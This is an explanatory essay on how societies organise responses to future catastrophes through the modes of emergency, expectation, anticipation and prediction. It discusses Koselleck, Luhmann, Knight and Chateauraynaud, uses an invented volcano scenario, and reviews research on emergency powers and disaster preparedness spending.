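# How societies organise responses to future catastrophes: emergency, expectation, anticipation and prediction

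## What does it mean to sort responses to danger by their relation to the future?

Every society lives with dangers that have not yet caused harm, such as the next flood, the next epidemic or the failure of a dam. People store grain, run fire drills, buy insurance, ban chemicals, work out how high a river could rise, or simply wait. A researcher can sort these responses by the type of danger, by who is in charge or by what they cost. A researcher can also sort them by time, according to how each response connects what people do now with what they think will happen later. The typology discussed here does this with four modes (emergency, expectation, anticipation and prediction), and readers need a few older ideas from history, sociology and economics to follow it.

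A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as an earthquake fault or a virus, even if it never does. A catastrophe is harm so large that the society it strikes cannot cope by its ordinary means. An existential catastrophe kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, for example through a collapse from which nobody can recover.

The definition of catastrophe contains no number, because the same loss can be bearable for one group and ruinous for another. In *Risk* (2017, first published in English in 1993), the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann uses the term "disaster threshold" for the point at which people would experience a misfortune as a disaster. He argues that people accept the result of a probability calculation only if the possible misfortune, however unlikely, falls below this threshold. Subsistence farmers avoid gambles because one bad season could leave them without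 seed, and entrepreneurs who are short of cash behave similarly. Luhmann adds that the threshold probably differs between the person who takes a decision and the people who have to live with it, so he has little hope that a calculation will bring them to agree.

### Experience and expectation

In *Futures Past*, a collection of essays first published in German in 1979, the historian Reinhart Koselleck describes two inseparable parts of how people relate to time. The "space of experience" is the past as it is present in people now, including their memories, habits they no longer notice, and what families and institutions have handed down to them. The "horizon of expectation" is the future as it is present in people now, including hope, fear, curiosity and rational analysis. Koselleck's "expectation" is therefore much broader than the mode of the same name.

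Koselleck calls experience a space because many layers of earlier time lie in it together, in no particular order, and he calls expectation a horizon because nobody ever reaches it. He retells a Soviet joke in which Khrushchev announces that communism is already visible on the horizon. A listener looks up "horizon" and finds that it means a line that retreats as one approaches it.

A forecast shows how experience and expectation work together. The forecaster starts by diagnosing existing conditions and derives any probabilities from that past material. But people make forecasts because they fear or want something, and they have to consider more possibilities than can ever come true, so a forecast always contains more than experience supplies. Koselleck concludes that it is a mistake to derive either all of one's expectations from experience or none of them. His example is the French minister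 Turgot, who urged reforms on Louis XVI to save him from the fate of Charles I of England. Turgot was able to base his warning on events in another country more than a century earlier, although it did not help the king.

Koselleck argues that in modern Europe people's expectations moved away from their experience. Two hundred years before he wrote, peasants made up as much as 80 percent of the population in many parts of the continent. They lived by the harvest, learned their skills from their parents, and met new techniques so slowly that nothing they knew became useless. Their expectations could come almost entirely from their ancestors' experience. Prophecies of the end of the world did not change this, since they concerned the next world, and believers took the failure of one prophecy as a sign that the next was more likely to come true. Then science, overseas conquest, industry and the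 French Revolution broke the connection. Machiavelli had advised anyone who wished to foretell the future to look to the past, but Kant would not count a repetition of the past as a forecast, because he expected the future to be better. In 1851 the French writer Lamartine reported that he had lived under eight systems of rule and ten governments since 1790. Koselleck sums up the change as a rule that the less experience people have of a thing, the more they expect of it.

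Koselleck's evidence comes largely from philosophers, politicians and the history of political vocabulary, so it is better evidence of how educated Europeans wrote about time than of what a farmer in 1780 expected. He calls his picture of the peasant world oversimplified and dates the break earlier for politics and learning than for village life, but the direction of the change is hard to dispute.

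Simon (2018), in *(The Impossibility of) Acting Upon a Story That We Can Believe*, describes a darker version of this change in outlook. He argues that since the Second World War Western societies have increasingly pictured the future, above all in technology and ecology, as "unprecedented change", by which he means a complete disconnection from past conditions. People who face such change act to avoid the worst outcome and have no story that leads up to it, whereas believers in progress acted to bring about the best outcome of a story already under way.

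A danger of this sort strains any response that rests on experience. Forecasters have no earlier cases to base a diagnosis on, and officials cannot copy what worked last time. After a flood, engineers raise the dyke, and Koselleck makes the general point that people learn when events turn out differently from what they expected. That kind of learning needs survivors and a second attempt, and an existential catastrophe allows neither. The fact that humans have not gone extinct so far is also little comfort, because anyone alive to consult the record must live in a world where extinction has not happened yet.

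Even so, few dangers are entirely new. A virus that no doctor has seen before still spreads through households, airports and hospitals that doctors know well. Koselleck ends his essay with the related thought that people can accumulate experience only because some structures in history repeat themselves. The practical task is to find out which parts of a new danger past records cover.

### Risk and danger

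Luhmann's best-known distinction, between risk and danger, is more about blame than knowledge. He calls a possible harm a risk when people attribute it to a decision, and a danger when they attribute it to something outside, such as nature, God or other people's conduct. He contrasts risk with danger rather than with safety because he argues that no decision is free of possible harm. Doing nothing also counts as a decision if somebody could have acted.

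Iguchi's *Risk Sociology and the Fukushima Nuclear Disaster* uses Luhmann's distinction between risk and danger to analyse the dispute over what caused the 2011 disaster and who was responsible. An accident is a risk for the people who decide to build and run a nuclear plant, because they would cause the loss themselves, and a danger for residents who had no part in the decision, because it comes to them from outside. Since a tsunami struck the plant, people could describe the disaster as an act of nature, but they could equally describe it as the result of choices about where to put the reactors and how high to build the sea wall. Iguchi calls this a conflict of attribution.

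Better measurement would not end such a conflict, because two groups can agree on the probability of an accident and the damage it would do, and still disagree about whether anyone had the right to expose others to it. The boundary between risk and danger also moves over time. Once engineers know how to build a sea wall, flooding becomes a risk for a town without one, though it was a danger for earlier generations. The French philosopher François Ewald, in a passage that Kaufmann quotes, says that people once ascribed disasters to God and his providence but now ascribe them to human responsibility. Luhmann's history of the word "risk" fits with this. Older civilisations handled an uncertain future through divination and ideas of sin. The term "risk" spread in Europe between the late Middle Ages and the early modern period, partly through maritime trade contracts that settled who would bear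 a loss.

Luhmann's distinction describes how observers attribute harm, but it includes no rule for deciding which of them is right. A court assigning liability for a meltdown therefore needs other standards.

### The future people imagine and the future that arrives

Luhmann also distinguishes the present future, which is the future as people picture it today, from the future present, which is the state of affairs that will exist when that time arrives. A flood map for 2050 belongs to the present future, and the river in 2050 belongs to the future present.

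People's picture of the future can differ from the future that arrives, most obviously because they know too little. Elena Esposito (2014), in *Impossible Synchronization*, is more interested in another reason, which is that people act on the picture and so change what arrives. Her example is financial risk management before the crash of 2008. The models covered only those courses of the market that someone could imagine at the time, although there were enough of them to make the future look open. The models also described how markets would move if nobody used the models, but banks hedged and traded on the results and so changed the market that arrived.

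Esposito concludes that the models failed because they were correct and people followed them. This is probably too simple, since models also fail through thin data and bad assumptions, and she gives no way to tell how much each cause contributed to the crash. It is easier to accept the more modest claim, which Koselleck also makes, that issuing a forecast changes the situation it describes. In disasters, this change can reduce harm or increase it. If a storm warning leads a town to evacuate, fewer people die than the warning predicted, while a reassuring map may lead people to build houses on low ground.

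Old forecasts survive, so historians can compare them with what happened. In *Die Zukunft des 20. Jahrhunderts* (The Future of the Twentieth Century), Hölscher (2017) writes that nothing ages faster than past ideas of the future, and that such ideas have often had large effects whether or not they came true. He also disagrees with Koselleck, who holds that experience and expectation are different in kind. Hölscher sees only a difference of degree, because knowledge of the past is present knowledge too, and researchers keep revising it. Flood research gives some support to his view, since estimates of how often a river floods change whenever someone finds traces of an older flood. But Koselleck seems right about events that have never happened, which matter most here, because researchers can only revise the record of events that did happen.

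### Odds, and the lack of them

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight drew a further distinction, between risk that people can measure and uncertainty that they cannot. He wanted to explain why firms make profits. A firm that knows the odds of a loss can insure against it or add the average cost to its prices, and competition will then remove any special gain. Knight argued that profit is what remains for those who take on uncertainty.

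Measurable risk has a simple formula, which *Risk as an Interdisciplinary Research Area* gives as the probability of an event multiplied by the extent of the damage:

expected loss = p × D

Insurance began with ships at the end of the Middle Ages. Suppose, for example, that 20 of every 1,000 ships on a route sink each year, and that each ship with its cargo is worth 10,000 ducats. The expected loss is 0.02 × 10,000 = 200 ducats per ship. An insurer who covers many ships at somewhat more than 200 ducats each will usually stay in business, because the losses average out.

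The calculation requires a large group of similar cases and a common unit for the losses, such as money or deaths. When no such group exists, the uncertainty is Knightian. If one expert puts the yearly chance of some new disaster at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 100,000, their expected losses differ by a factor of a thousand, and no record of past cases can show which estimate is closer to the truth. For an existential catastrophe, it is also far from clear what unit would measure D.

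Many decision theorists reject Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. They argue that anyone who has to choose will act as if some probability were true, so it is better to state the number openly and revise it as evidence comes in. This is a fair point about individual choices, but it is less persuasive for public decisions, where the people who must bear the consequences can ask where the number came from. The dispute is over whether a probability based on judgement alone deserves as much weight as one based on records of a thousand ships. Luhmann admires Knight's work but thinks the distinction has become dogma. He asks why disciplines that don't need to explain company profits should take their concept of risk from an economist who was trying to explain them.

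Knight and Luhmann use the word "risk" for different things, which causes much confusion. Knight calls a possible loss a risk if its odds can be measured and an uncertainty if they cannot. Luhmann calls it a risk for people if it could result from their own decision, and a danger if it comes from outside their control. River flooding with a century of gauge readings is a risk in Knight's sense, but it is a danger in Luhmann's sense to a farmer downstream. The first trial of an untested technology is an uncertainty in Knight's sense, but it is a risk in Luhmann's sense for the company that runs it.

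### Types for comparison

A typology of responses to danger is a set of what the sociologist Max Weber called ideal types. A researcher builds an ideal type by exaggerating certain features of real cases and leaving out the rest to form a consistent picture. "Ideal" means that the type exists as an idea, not that it is desirable. No office has ever matched Weber's pure bureaucracy, in which written rules settle everything, but a researcher can compare a real office with it, see where they differ, and ask why.

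Koselleck treats progress as one way of relating experience to expectation, with a history of its own, which is a reason not to read the four modes as stages in a society's advance from helpless waiting to scientific calculation. *Introduction for Sediments of Time*, which opens a later collection of his essays, presents his categories as an "analytical grid" and denies that they amount to a philosophy of history. The financial crisis also supplies a counterexample to reading the modes as stages. In 2009 the United States government tested its large banks against scenarios that it called severe but plausible. According to Esposito, who follows the geographer Paul Langley, officials used historical data and assumptions about growth, unemployment and house prices to assess whether a bank could survive a very unlikely shock, largely without regard to how probable the shock was. If the modes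 were stages, this would be a step back from the probability models that came before. Esposito thinks that the tests restored confidence and marked the beginning of the end of the crisis, though other rescue measures were running at the same time and her account does not separate their effects.

The test also shows how thoroughly real institutions mix the types. Officials designed it during an emergency, built it from forecasting tools, and used it to prepare banks for events they did not claim to foresee. It is more useful to ask which mode governed each part, for instance who set the timetable and what counted as a pass, than to argue about which single mode the test belongs to.

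Some scholars distrust this kind of sorting. In *Just Out of Our Reach*, Andersson (2024) reviews a book that arranges futures into pairs such as open and closed or imagined and calculated. She calls these pairs unproductive or even false, because the future is all of those things at once. Her objection has most force against claims about the future itself. The modes classify what people do about a danger, and a flood agency can calculate at one time and imagine at another without contradiction. Her other point is harder to answer. She writes that people seldom lack knowledge of what is coming, but very often cannot agree on which knowledge matters, or lack the will or capacity to act on it. Sorting responses by their relation to the future can show that a ministry plans on a good flood forecast, but it leaves out money and power, and whether anyone pays for a dyke depends on both.

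## Where does the four-part typology come from, and what separates the modes?

The four modes most likely come from Francis Chateauraynaud, a sociologist at the École des hautes études en sciences sociales in Paris. His slides *Les scénarisations du futur en régime de controverse* (2012), for a conference in Namur, Belgium, set out eight "regimes of enunciation", or ways of speaking about the future: *urgence* (emergency), *attente* (expectation), *anticipation*, *prévision* (prediction), *prospective* (foresight), *promesse* (promise), *prophétie* (prophecy) and science fiction. The first four make up the four-part typology.

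Chateauraynaud's essay on "visionary activity" followed in 2013, in *Du risque à la menace* (From Risk to Threat), a collection edited by Dominique Bourg, Pierre-Benoît Joly and Alain Kaufmann. The table of contents on the French bookseller Lavoisier's site lists sections of the essay on "already and not yet" and on regimes of enunciation. The slides cover both topics too, so the essay very probably develops the same scheme. Chateauraynaud and his colleague Josquin Debaz then used the regimes in their book *Aux bords de l'irréversible* (On the Edges of the Irreversible, 2017). According to a review by Chambru (2018), the regimes are one of three "matrices" the book uses to describe how people construct futures. The other two cover time scales and the practices that bring a future about.

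It is uncertain who cut Chateauraynaud's eight regimes to four. He later drew up his own list of four, but it is a different one. *Les figures de l'irréversibilité dans les causes environnementales* (Chateauraynaud, 2021) sorts environmental futures into collapse, technological breakthrough, regulation and local alternatives, and assigns a mixture of the older regimes to each. It places *attente* with prophecy and science fiction under collapse, and puts *urgence* and *prévision* together under regulation. Other writers have kept to the earlier version, including Canabate (2020), whose report for the French environment ministry on stories of collapse, *Les récits de l'effondrement*, takes the regimes from the Namur talk. It is safest to treat the four modes as someone's selection from Chateauraynaud's eight, and not to hold him responsible for what it leaves out.

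### How people argue about what is coming

Chateauraynaud belongs to a French school called pragmatic sociology, which studies what people do and argue in particular situations and takes their judgements seriously. Agrobiosciences, a French organisation, credits him with coining *lanceur d'alerte*, the French term for a whistle-blower. The people he studies often face dangers they cannot see, such as radiation or asbestos fibres, which may cause harm decades later. His *La sociologie pragmatique à l'épreuve des risques* examines how people outside official networks gain a lasting *prise*, or hold, on such a danger by connecting striking past events with what might happen next.

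According to the Namur slides, speakers refer to the past with phrases such as "there has already been an event of this kind" and to the future with "soon". To be credible, a vision of the future also needs a time scale, a model of how one thing leads to another, and a course of action. Someone who claims that a reactor will fail within ten years because its steel is ageing, and that the operator must close it now, has supplied all three, and opponents can attack each separately. Chateauraynaud thinks that such disputes are largely about how much time is at stake and how far the outcome is already settled. In the short term people treat the future as already here, and in the medium term as something in preparation. Beyond that they rely on scenarios, and on the longest scales they have only conjectures that nobody can prove.

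Controversies of this kind can last for decades, and arguments pass from one to another. Chateauraynaud (2011), in *Sociologie argumentative et dynamique des controverses*, gives the example of the climate argument in the revival of nuclear power in Europe. Chambru reports that much of the seemingly new French dispute over shale gas came from earlier campaigns against nuclear power, including the charge that protesters only objected to having a plant near their own homes.

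An early working paper, *Nanosciences et technoprophéties* (2006), illustrates the method. Chateauraynaud used software to search more than 800 French texts about nanotechnology for expressions that refer to the future. It found 1,134, including 167 uses of *demain* (tomorrow) and 96 of *bientôt* (soon), the highest rate in his collection of controversies. Texts on asbestos referred mainly to the past. Those on nuclear power covered the long term but repeatedly referred to past accidents, above all Chernobyl.

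These counts are weak evidence. Chateauraynaud chose the nanotechnology texts partly for how they represented the future, so a high score was likely. He also counted 680 signs of irreversibility, but 438 of them were *de plus en plus* (more and more) or *désormais* (from now on), which French writers use on almost any subject. He calls the study hasty and in many ways unsatisfactory.

Chateauraynaud's close reading is more convincing. In 2004 an expert told a meeting at the French Senate that, according to extrapolations, electronic components would shrink to about ten nanometres by 2010, and that single molecules should then take over. A hurried listener would conclude that electronics was about to change completely. Chateauraynaud points out that someone who attended only to the verbs and hedges would learn that extrapolations allow people to think that something ought to happen. The eight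 regimes seem to have come from this sort of reading, so their value depends on whether other readers would sort the same statements the same way.

The 2017 book also gives some reason to be cautious about neat typologies. According to Chambru, its authors distrust global concepts, and the book contains no instructions that a reader could apply unchanged to a new case.

The typology also differs from its source in that it classifies ways of organising a response, whereas Chateauraynaud's regimes are ways of speaking. The difference is small in some places, because his table has a column for the "logic of action" and his standard case of *urgence* is an official activating a rescue plan. But a minister can talk about an emergency for years without the ministry acting on it. An organisation's budget, staff and deadlines are therefore better evidence of its mode than its speeches.

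### Attente and prévision in English

The French noun *attente* means both expecting and waiting. Chateauraynaud describes it as "suspended time" that calls for patience. During it, people have no single view of what may come. His standard case is a breakdown, where people wait for something to start working again. Passengers on a stopped train are in *attente*, and they are waiting for a good event.

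Translating *attente* as "expectation" loses the patience, the boredom and the sense that time has stopped. "Expectation" also suggests that people know what they are expecting, so the typology's definition, in which a catastrophe is coming at an unknown date, adds something that is not in the source. The word is also confusing because economists use terms such as "expected loss" for a calculated figure, which belongs under prediction. In favour of "expectation", Chateauraynaud writes that in *attente* the *horizon d'attente* keeps moving, and *horizon d'attente* is the usual French phrase for Koselleck's "horizon of expectation". "Waiting" would be closer to the source's example, but it would hide the watching and storing that people do in the meantime.

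*Prévision* is the everyday French word for a forecast, such as a weather or budget forecast. The related verb *prévoir* can mean to foresee something or to provide for it, and Chateauraynaud lists planning alongside models and extrapolation. "Prediction" sounds more like a single claim that turns out true or false, which poorly describes his own examples, such as projections of world population calculated from assumed birth and death rates. The typology makes sense only if "prediction" covers forecasts and projections as well.

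The two French words also have different connotations. A French glossary, *Petit glossaire du futur pour une lecture démocratique de notre avenir*, groups *prévision* with plans and trends, among the tools people use to think about the future, and *attente* with fears and hopes, which are more personal. English readers can easily miss this difference because an economist's expectations and predictions are often the same numbers.

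### The modes side by side

In the table, ordinary type paraphrases Chateauraynaud's table of 2012, and italics mark inferences from it or from the definitions of the modes.

| | Emergency | Expectation | Anticipation | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Time left to act** | Less than the action needs | *Unknown*; time seems suspended | Enough, for people who start before it is too late | Calculated, *if the model gives a date* |
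| **Knowledge relied on** | *Reports of what is happening now* | No single view of what may come; *memory and custom* | Earlier experience and major precedents; *early signs* | Models, indicators and extrapolation |
| **Typical actor** | *Rescue services and crisis staff* | *Households, lookouts and keepers of stores* | *Planners, regulators and people who raise alarms* | *Forecasting offices, statisticians and insurers* |
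| **Typical action** | Setting off a rescue plan | Being patient; *watching and keeping reserves* | Preparing and taking precautions early | Projecting and planning |
| **Characteristic failure** | Harmful decisions under pressure, especially where preparation was lacking | Inaction and lost time | Reading too much into weak signals, or moving too fast | Naive projection of the past, or a framing that shuts out other futures |

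The entire row of typical actors is inferred. The source does not list typical actors for each mode, and doing so would be hard because the same mayor may speak of urgency one day and forecasts the next.

The row of failures comes from a column that Chateauraynaud calls "form of critique", which lists critics' accusations against each regime. The table does not show how often these accusations are correct. People who practise anticipation face two opposite charges, because critics also blame them for lack of vigilance.

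Anticipation is also less independent of the other modes than it looks in a table. Chateauraynaud defines it partly by contrast, as a way out of the choice between urgency and waiting, and he uses the English word "preparedness" for how people manage this. His standard cases are alerts about climate, biodiversity and pandemics, and uses of the precautionary principle. Forecasters also work on climate and pandemics, so the type of danger does not determine the mode. It is more useful to ask what kind of news would make people change what they are doing.

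### A town below a volcano

Suppose a town of 20,000 people lies in a valley below a snow-covered volcano that last erupted 300 years ago. The greatest danger is that an eruption would melt the snow and send a mudflow straight down the valley. One night, instruments record 60 small earthquakes under the summit. This example, including its figures, is invented to compare the effects of the same news in each mode.

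If the town relies on prediction, the earthquakes matter because they change a number. Geologists have found traces of six eruptions in the past 3,000 years, an average of one every 500 years. If eruptions come at random and at a steady rate, the chance of one in any year is about 0.2 percent, and the chance of at least one in the next 30 years is

1 − (1 − 0.002)³⁰ ≈ 0.058

or roughly 6 percent. The council has used this figure to decide against a new hospital on the valley floor. After the earthquakes, the geologists may raise the chance of an eruption in the coming month to, say, 5 percent, and the council will order people to leave if that crosses a limit it has set. The weak point is the record. Six eruptions are very few, and the steady rate is an assumption that the mountain may not share.

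In a town that relies on expectation, the earthquakes confirm what everyone already believes. Grandparents have passed on stories of the last eruption, and everyone is sure there will be another, though nobody claims to know whether it will come in this lifetime. Families keep masks and drinking water, and a lookout watches the summit, just as they did before the earthquakes. This costs little and needs no geologist, but after 40 quiet years the masks will have perished and the council will have stopped paying the lookout.

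A council that practises anticipation decides beforehand how it will respond to the earthquakes. Under its plan, if the instruments record more than 50 in a day, drivers will move the hospital's patients out of the valley and the schools will close. The council chose 50 after studying what happened before eruptions elsewhere, and it can act without knowing the probability of an eruption tonight. If no eruption follows, shopkeepers will complain that the council overreacted. The plan may still be sound even if the response was unnecessary that night, because a threshold high enough to prevent every false alarm would probably delay the response too long when an eruption was coming.

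Now suppose the volcano erupts and a mudflow starts down the valley. It will reach the town in 40 minutes, and a full evacuation by road takes three hours. This is an emergency in Chateauraynaud's sense, because the action needs more time than the situation allows. More earthquakes would matter only if they changed what the rescuers should do in the next few minutes. The officer in charge has to choose which streets to clear first, with poor information and no time to consult anyone.

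What the town did earlier largely determines how short of time it is. Regular drills might cut the evacuation from three hours to 90 minutes, which is still 50 minutes too long. If everyone could walk to refuges on high ground in 25 minutes, they would get there 15 minutes before the mudflow. Time would still constrain every decision, but the officer would no longer have to choose which streets to abandon.

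## How does emergency organise a response, and what does it cost?

The officer in the town below the volcano had 40 minutes. A government facing an epidemic may have days or weeks, but it is still short of time if its ordinary procedures take months. In an emergency, officials drop some of those procedures and promise to restore them later.

*Temporalstrukturen des Ausnahmezustands* (Time Structures of the State of Emergency; Brodocz, Schölzel and Suntrup, 2023) treats President Emmanuel Macron's address to the French on 16 March 2020 as a textbook case because it followed the usual steps so closely. Macron began by declaring that the coronavirus epidemic, a distant idea only days earlier, had become an immediate and urgent reality, and that France was at war with the virus. Exceptional measures then replaced ordinary procedure: schools, restaurants and shops closed, people lost much of their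 freedom of movement, and Macron postponed local elections. He also announced a law on a "state of health emergency", which concentrated authority in a few hands by letting the government rule largely by decree.

The justification for all this was lack of time. In the seventeenth century John Locke, who generally distrusted strong rulers, accepted that a ruler needed some power to act without a law, or even against one, because parliament was not always sitting and worked too slowly. He allowed this only until parliament could properly meet. Macron likewise promised a return to normal, calling his measures exceptional and temporary. In the Roman republic, the consuls appointed a dictator at the Senate's request. He held almost unlimited power for at most six months and had to resign once he had restored order.

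Brodocz and colleagues compare the Roman office to a switch between normal and exceptional times. Governments can also respond to an emergency without suspending normal law. West Germany passed emergency laws in 1968, but no German government has used them. In 2020 parliament instead amended the ordinary law on infectious diseases, and the restrictions that followed were the largest in the history of the Federal Republic.

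### Machinery built in advance

In *The Government of Emergency* (2021), Stephen Collier and the sociologist Andrew Lakoff trace how, through the Depression, the Second World War and the Cold War, the United States came to keep a permanent apparatus for emergencies that had not happened. Reformers in the 1920s and 1930s wanted a president who could act quickly in a war or an economic crisis without becoming a despot. Lakoff told Nucho, in an interview in *Succeeding through Failure*, that they placed the emergency machinery inside the procedures of normal government.

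Much of the thinking about emergency came from bombing. American air planners of the 1930s asked how to cut the "vital arteries" of an enemy's war production. After 1945, Air Force analysts found that German factories had kept making weapons under massive attack because they had spare capacity and could substitute one input for another. Cold War planners then used the same analysis to ask which American systems a Soviet attack would cripple, and their successors extended it to natural disasters and pandemics. In *Vital Systems Security*, Collier and Lakoff (2015) use the title phrase to mean protecting the linked systems, such as electricity, water and transport, on which collective life depends.

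This approach influenced two familiar ideas from the Covid pandemic. "Essential workers" were people whose jobs kept critical infrastructure running. "Flattening the curve" meant spreading infections over time so that hospitals could cope, rather than reducing the total number of cases. Lakoff thinks Americans agree more readily on keeping such systems running than on providing welfare. But the federal office at the centre is small and mostly coordinates other agencies. It depends on competent leaders and good relations between federal, state and local officials.

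Officials test their readiness with exercises because the real event may never come. If it does and the response goes badly, they usually call for more exercises, more assessments and better warnings, which is why Lakoff says that preparedness "succeeds even when it fails". His remark slightly understates the value of exercises, which can reveal that a hospital's generator doesn't start. But they are much less likely to reveal that residents will ignore an evacuation order because they distrust whoever gives it.

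### Law and finance before the event

Imagined emergencies also affect institutions that do no rescue work. Opitz and Tellmann (2015) argue in *Future emergencies* that picturing the future as sudden and potentially catastrophic reinforces the way finance already deals with the future, but undermines liberal law. They build on Luhmann's theory that different parts of society handle time differently.

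A criminal court can convict people only for something they have already done, and charge, evidence, verdict and appeal follow one another at a set pace. A government that fears a sudden attack wants to act before there is any act to judge. If it detains someone for what they might do, they cannot defend themselves with an alibi. In an earlier article, Opitz likewise analysed exceptions to the law as a conflict between different ways of relating to past and future events.

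Financial firms, by contrast, already make money from events that may never happen. The buyer of a catastrophe bond receives high interest but loses the investment if a specified hurricane or earthquake occurs. If people become more afraid of hurricanes, firms that sell hurricane cover do more of their usual business.

The contrast works best for criminal law. Courts also issue injunctions against future harm, and building codes are entirely about preventing future collapses. The financial half of the argument is about imagined emergencies. Finance can profit from the prospect of a catastrophe, but a real one can leave banks needing rescue and finance dependent on emergency government. In 2012 Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank, promised to do "whatever it takes" to save the euro.

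### Do extra powers save lives?

In *The Effectiveness of Emergency Constitutions after Natural Disasters*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) find that more people die in natural disasters where the constitution gives the executive more advantages in an emergency. This association is the opposite of what defenders of emergency powers usually expect. They argue that a government that can requisition boats, order doctors to a flooded region and move money without a vote should save more lives.

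Their analysis covers up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, with at most 1,511 yearly observations, and counts only disasters that affected at least one inhabitant in a thousand. Each constitution receives scores from 0 to 1 on six points. Three measure how easily the government can declare an emergency, and three measure what it gains by doing so, such as the power to dissolve parliament, suspend rights, seize property or censor the press. In simplified form, the model is

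ln(deaths) = a + b × ln(people affected) + c × (powers gained) + controls

The term for people affected allows a comparison between disasters of similar size, and the controls include income, population, region and type of government. The coefficient c is positive and statistically significant, which means that extra powers are associated with more deaths. The power to suspend rights accounts for most of this effect. How easily an emergency can be declared makes no clear difference overall.

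Bjørnskov and Voigt suspect that many governments use disasters for other purposes, and they also find more conflict after disasters where the executive gains more power. But they find much the same association between stronger emergency powers and more deaths whether or not the government declared an emergency. If the powers caused the deaths, one would expect more deaths where governments formally invoked them. Bjørnskov and Voigt reply that a constitution can shape how a government behaves even without a declaration. The model also relies heavily on comparisons between countries, so the association could arise because sweeping powers are more common in states that govern badly in ways the controls miss. The study gives good reason to doubt that suspending rights saves lives in natural disasters, but weaker evidence that it causes deaths.

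### Relief wins votes

Emergency spending also competes with spending on preparation, and elections favour emergency spending. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) combines records of disaster damage, federal spending and presidential votes in American counties for the five elections from 1988 to 2004. Its model compares each county with itself over time and removes the national swing in each election.

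Between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness, in 2008 prices. Voters rewarded the president's party for the relief. An increase in relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points in the party's vote share, or roughly $27,000 of relief for each extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote.

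It did have an effect on damage. Healy and Malhotra estimate that 1 percent more preparedness spending over two four-year election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105 percent. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle and preparedness spending $670 million over two cycles, so the saving per dollar was

(0.01 × 0.00105 × $47.0 billion) ÷ (0.01 × 0.01 × $670 million) ≈ $7.37

for one cycle alone. The benefit continues, but a flood wall decays and money could have earned interest elsewhere. With 6 percent depreciation and 4 percent interest a year, the benefit shrinks by a factor of about 1.48 each cycle:

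$7.37/1.48 + $7.37/1.48² + … = $7.37/0.48 ≈ $15

The estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness saves $15 is less exact than it sounds. The standard error of the underlying estimate implies a 95 percent range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for the one-cycle saving. The $15 is also an average, and Healy and Malhotra point out that additional spending will save less per dollar if officials fund the most urgent projects first. Even the low end of the range is a decent return, so the case for spending more does not depend on the $15 figure.

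Voters seem to have rewarded direct payments rather than emergency relief in general. Relief won votes only when it was paid to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, and not when it was collective, such as clearing debris. Voters also didn't reward preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so a long wait for results is probably not the main obstacle to winning votes through preparedness.

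Later work also gives a more favourable picture of voters. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) reports research by the political scientist Michael Bechtel and a colleague, who attribute opposition to preparedness spending to a lack of information and misconceptions about its benefits. Lack of personal experience with disasters does not seem to explain it. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, drawing on a 2022 article by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, concludes that legislators underestimate public support for preparation. These findings need not contradict the election results, since people can support measures such as flood walls but fail to notice them when they vote.

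### Fear of the crowd

Officials sometimes withhold a warning, or send soldiers along with the rescuers, because they expect the public to panic. Sociologists have studied behaviour in fires, earthquakes and bombings since the 1950s and have found that mass panic is rare. Enrico Quarantelli, one of the founders of this research, linked panic to unusual conditions, above all a belief that the last way out is closing. People in danger more often look for relatives, help strangers and ask others whether a warning is real, and they tend to leave too late.

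If so, secrecy is usually a mistake, because it uses up the time people need to check a warning and decide what to do. Coercion also weakens a response, since police guarding shops cannot search houses. After Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005, the mayor ordered about 1,500 police officers to leave search and rescue and deal with looting. Paul Dumouchel, in *Catastrophes and Time*, describes how the authorities systematically sent people to the Superdome, a sports stadium, without adequate facilities or a clear policy for meeting their needs. False rumours spread there and the crowding added to the disaster, so the authorities were partly responsible for the crowd's confusion.

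The finding does not apply to every kind of alarm. Depositors rushing to withdraw their savings can bring down a bank without panicking, because each of them is sensibly trying to withdraw before the others do. A central banker therefore has a better argument for temporary secrecy than a flood official.

Bonnie Honig, a political theorist whom Brodocz and colleagues discuss, would rely much more on the public. She favours training many people as helpers and preparing plans and supplies so that they can start work without orders from the centre. Her proposal fits the research on panic well. It is less useful for tasks such as closing an airport, where one person has to decide for everyone.

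### Powers that outlast the danger

The most serious political objection to emergency government is that the promised return to normal may never come. After a hurricane early in his three-decade rule of the Dominican Republic, Rafael Trujillo declared martial law, imposed "emergency taxes" and used the disaster to consolidate his dictatorship. The change is often less dramatic, but the political theorist Jonathan White warns that extraordinary measures tend to become the next status quo. The philosopher Giorgio Agamben goes further and sees the state of exception as an increasingly dominant way of governing.

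Agamben's version is too sweeping. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy's review of early responses to Covid accepts that emergency powers raise the risk of abuse but rejects the idea that every use of them is a sign of abuse. Defenders of emergency constitutions argue that governments will act in a crisis with or without a special clause, so it is better to write the limits down beforehand. *The architecture of emergency constitutions* treats such clauses as a legal maximum on what a government may do, and calls them paradoxical because a government departs from normal constitutional order with the declared aim of restoring it. Voigt has suggested that the clauses can protect politicians from the urge to be seen doing something, and that exceptional measures passed as ordinary laws are more likely to become permanent.

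Bjørnskov and Voigt found that making emergencies easier to declare leads governments to declare more of them over natural disasters, though not over political turmoil. But governments sometimes break the rules. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 declarations and classed 115 of them, about one in seven, as unlawful. Autocracies broke their constitutions more often than democracies did. Declarations were also more likely to be unlawful where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them, perhaps because some governments skip that approval when they find it too slow.

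A sunset clause makes a power expire on a fixed date unless someone renews it, much like the six-month limit on Roman dictators. Its value depends on how hard renewal is. An American president has to renew a national emergency every year but only needs to issue a notice, and successive presidents kept the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 in force for more than 45 years. A power would be harder to renew out of habit if each renewal required a vote in parliament and a larger majority than the last. Courts also matter. In their comparison of Covid policy in Germany, Austria and Turkey, Tamara Ehs, Ece Göztepe and Matthias Lemke argue that breaches of the law go on doing harm after the crisis if nobody punishes them.

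### Harm without a first day

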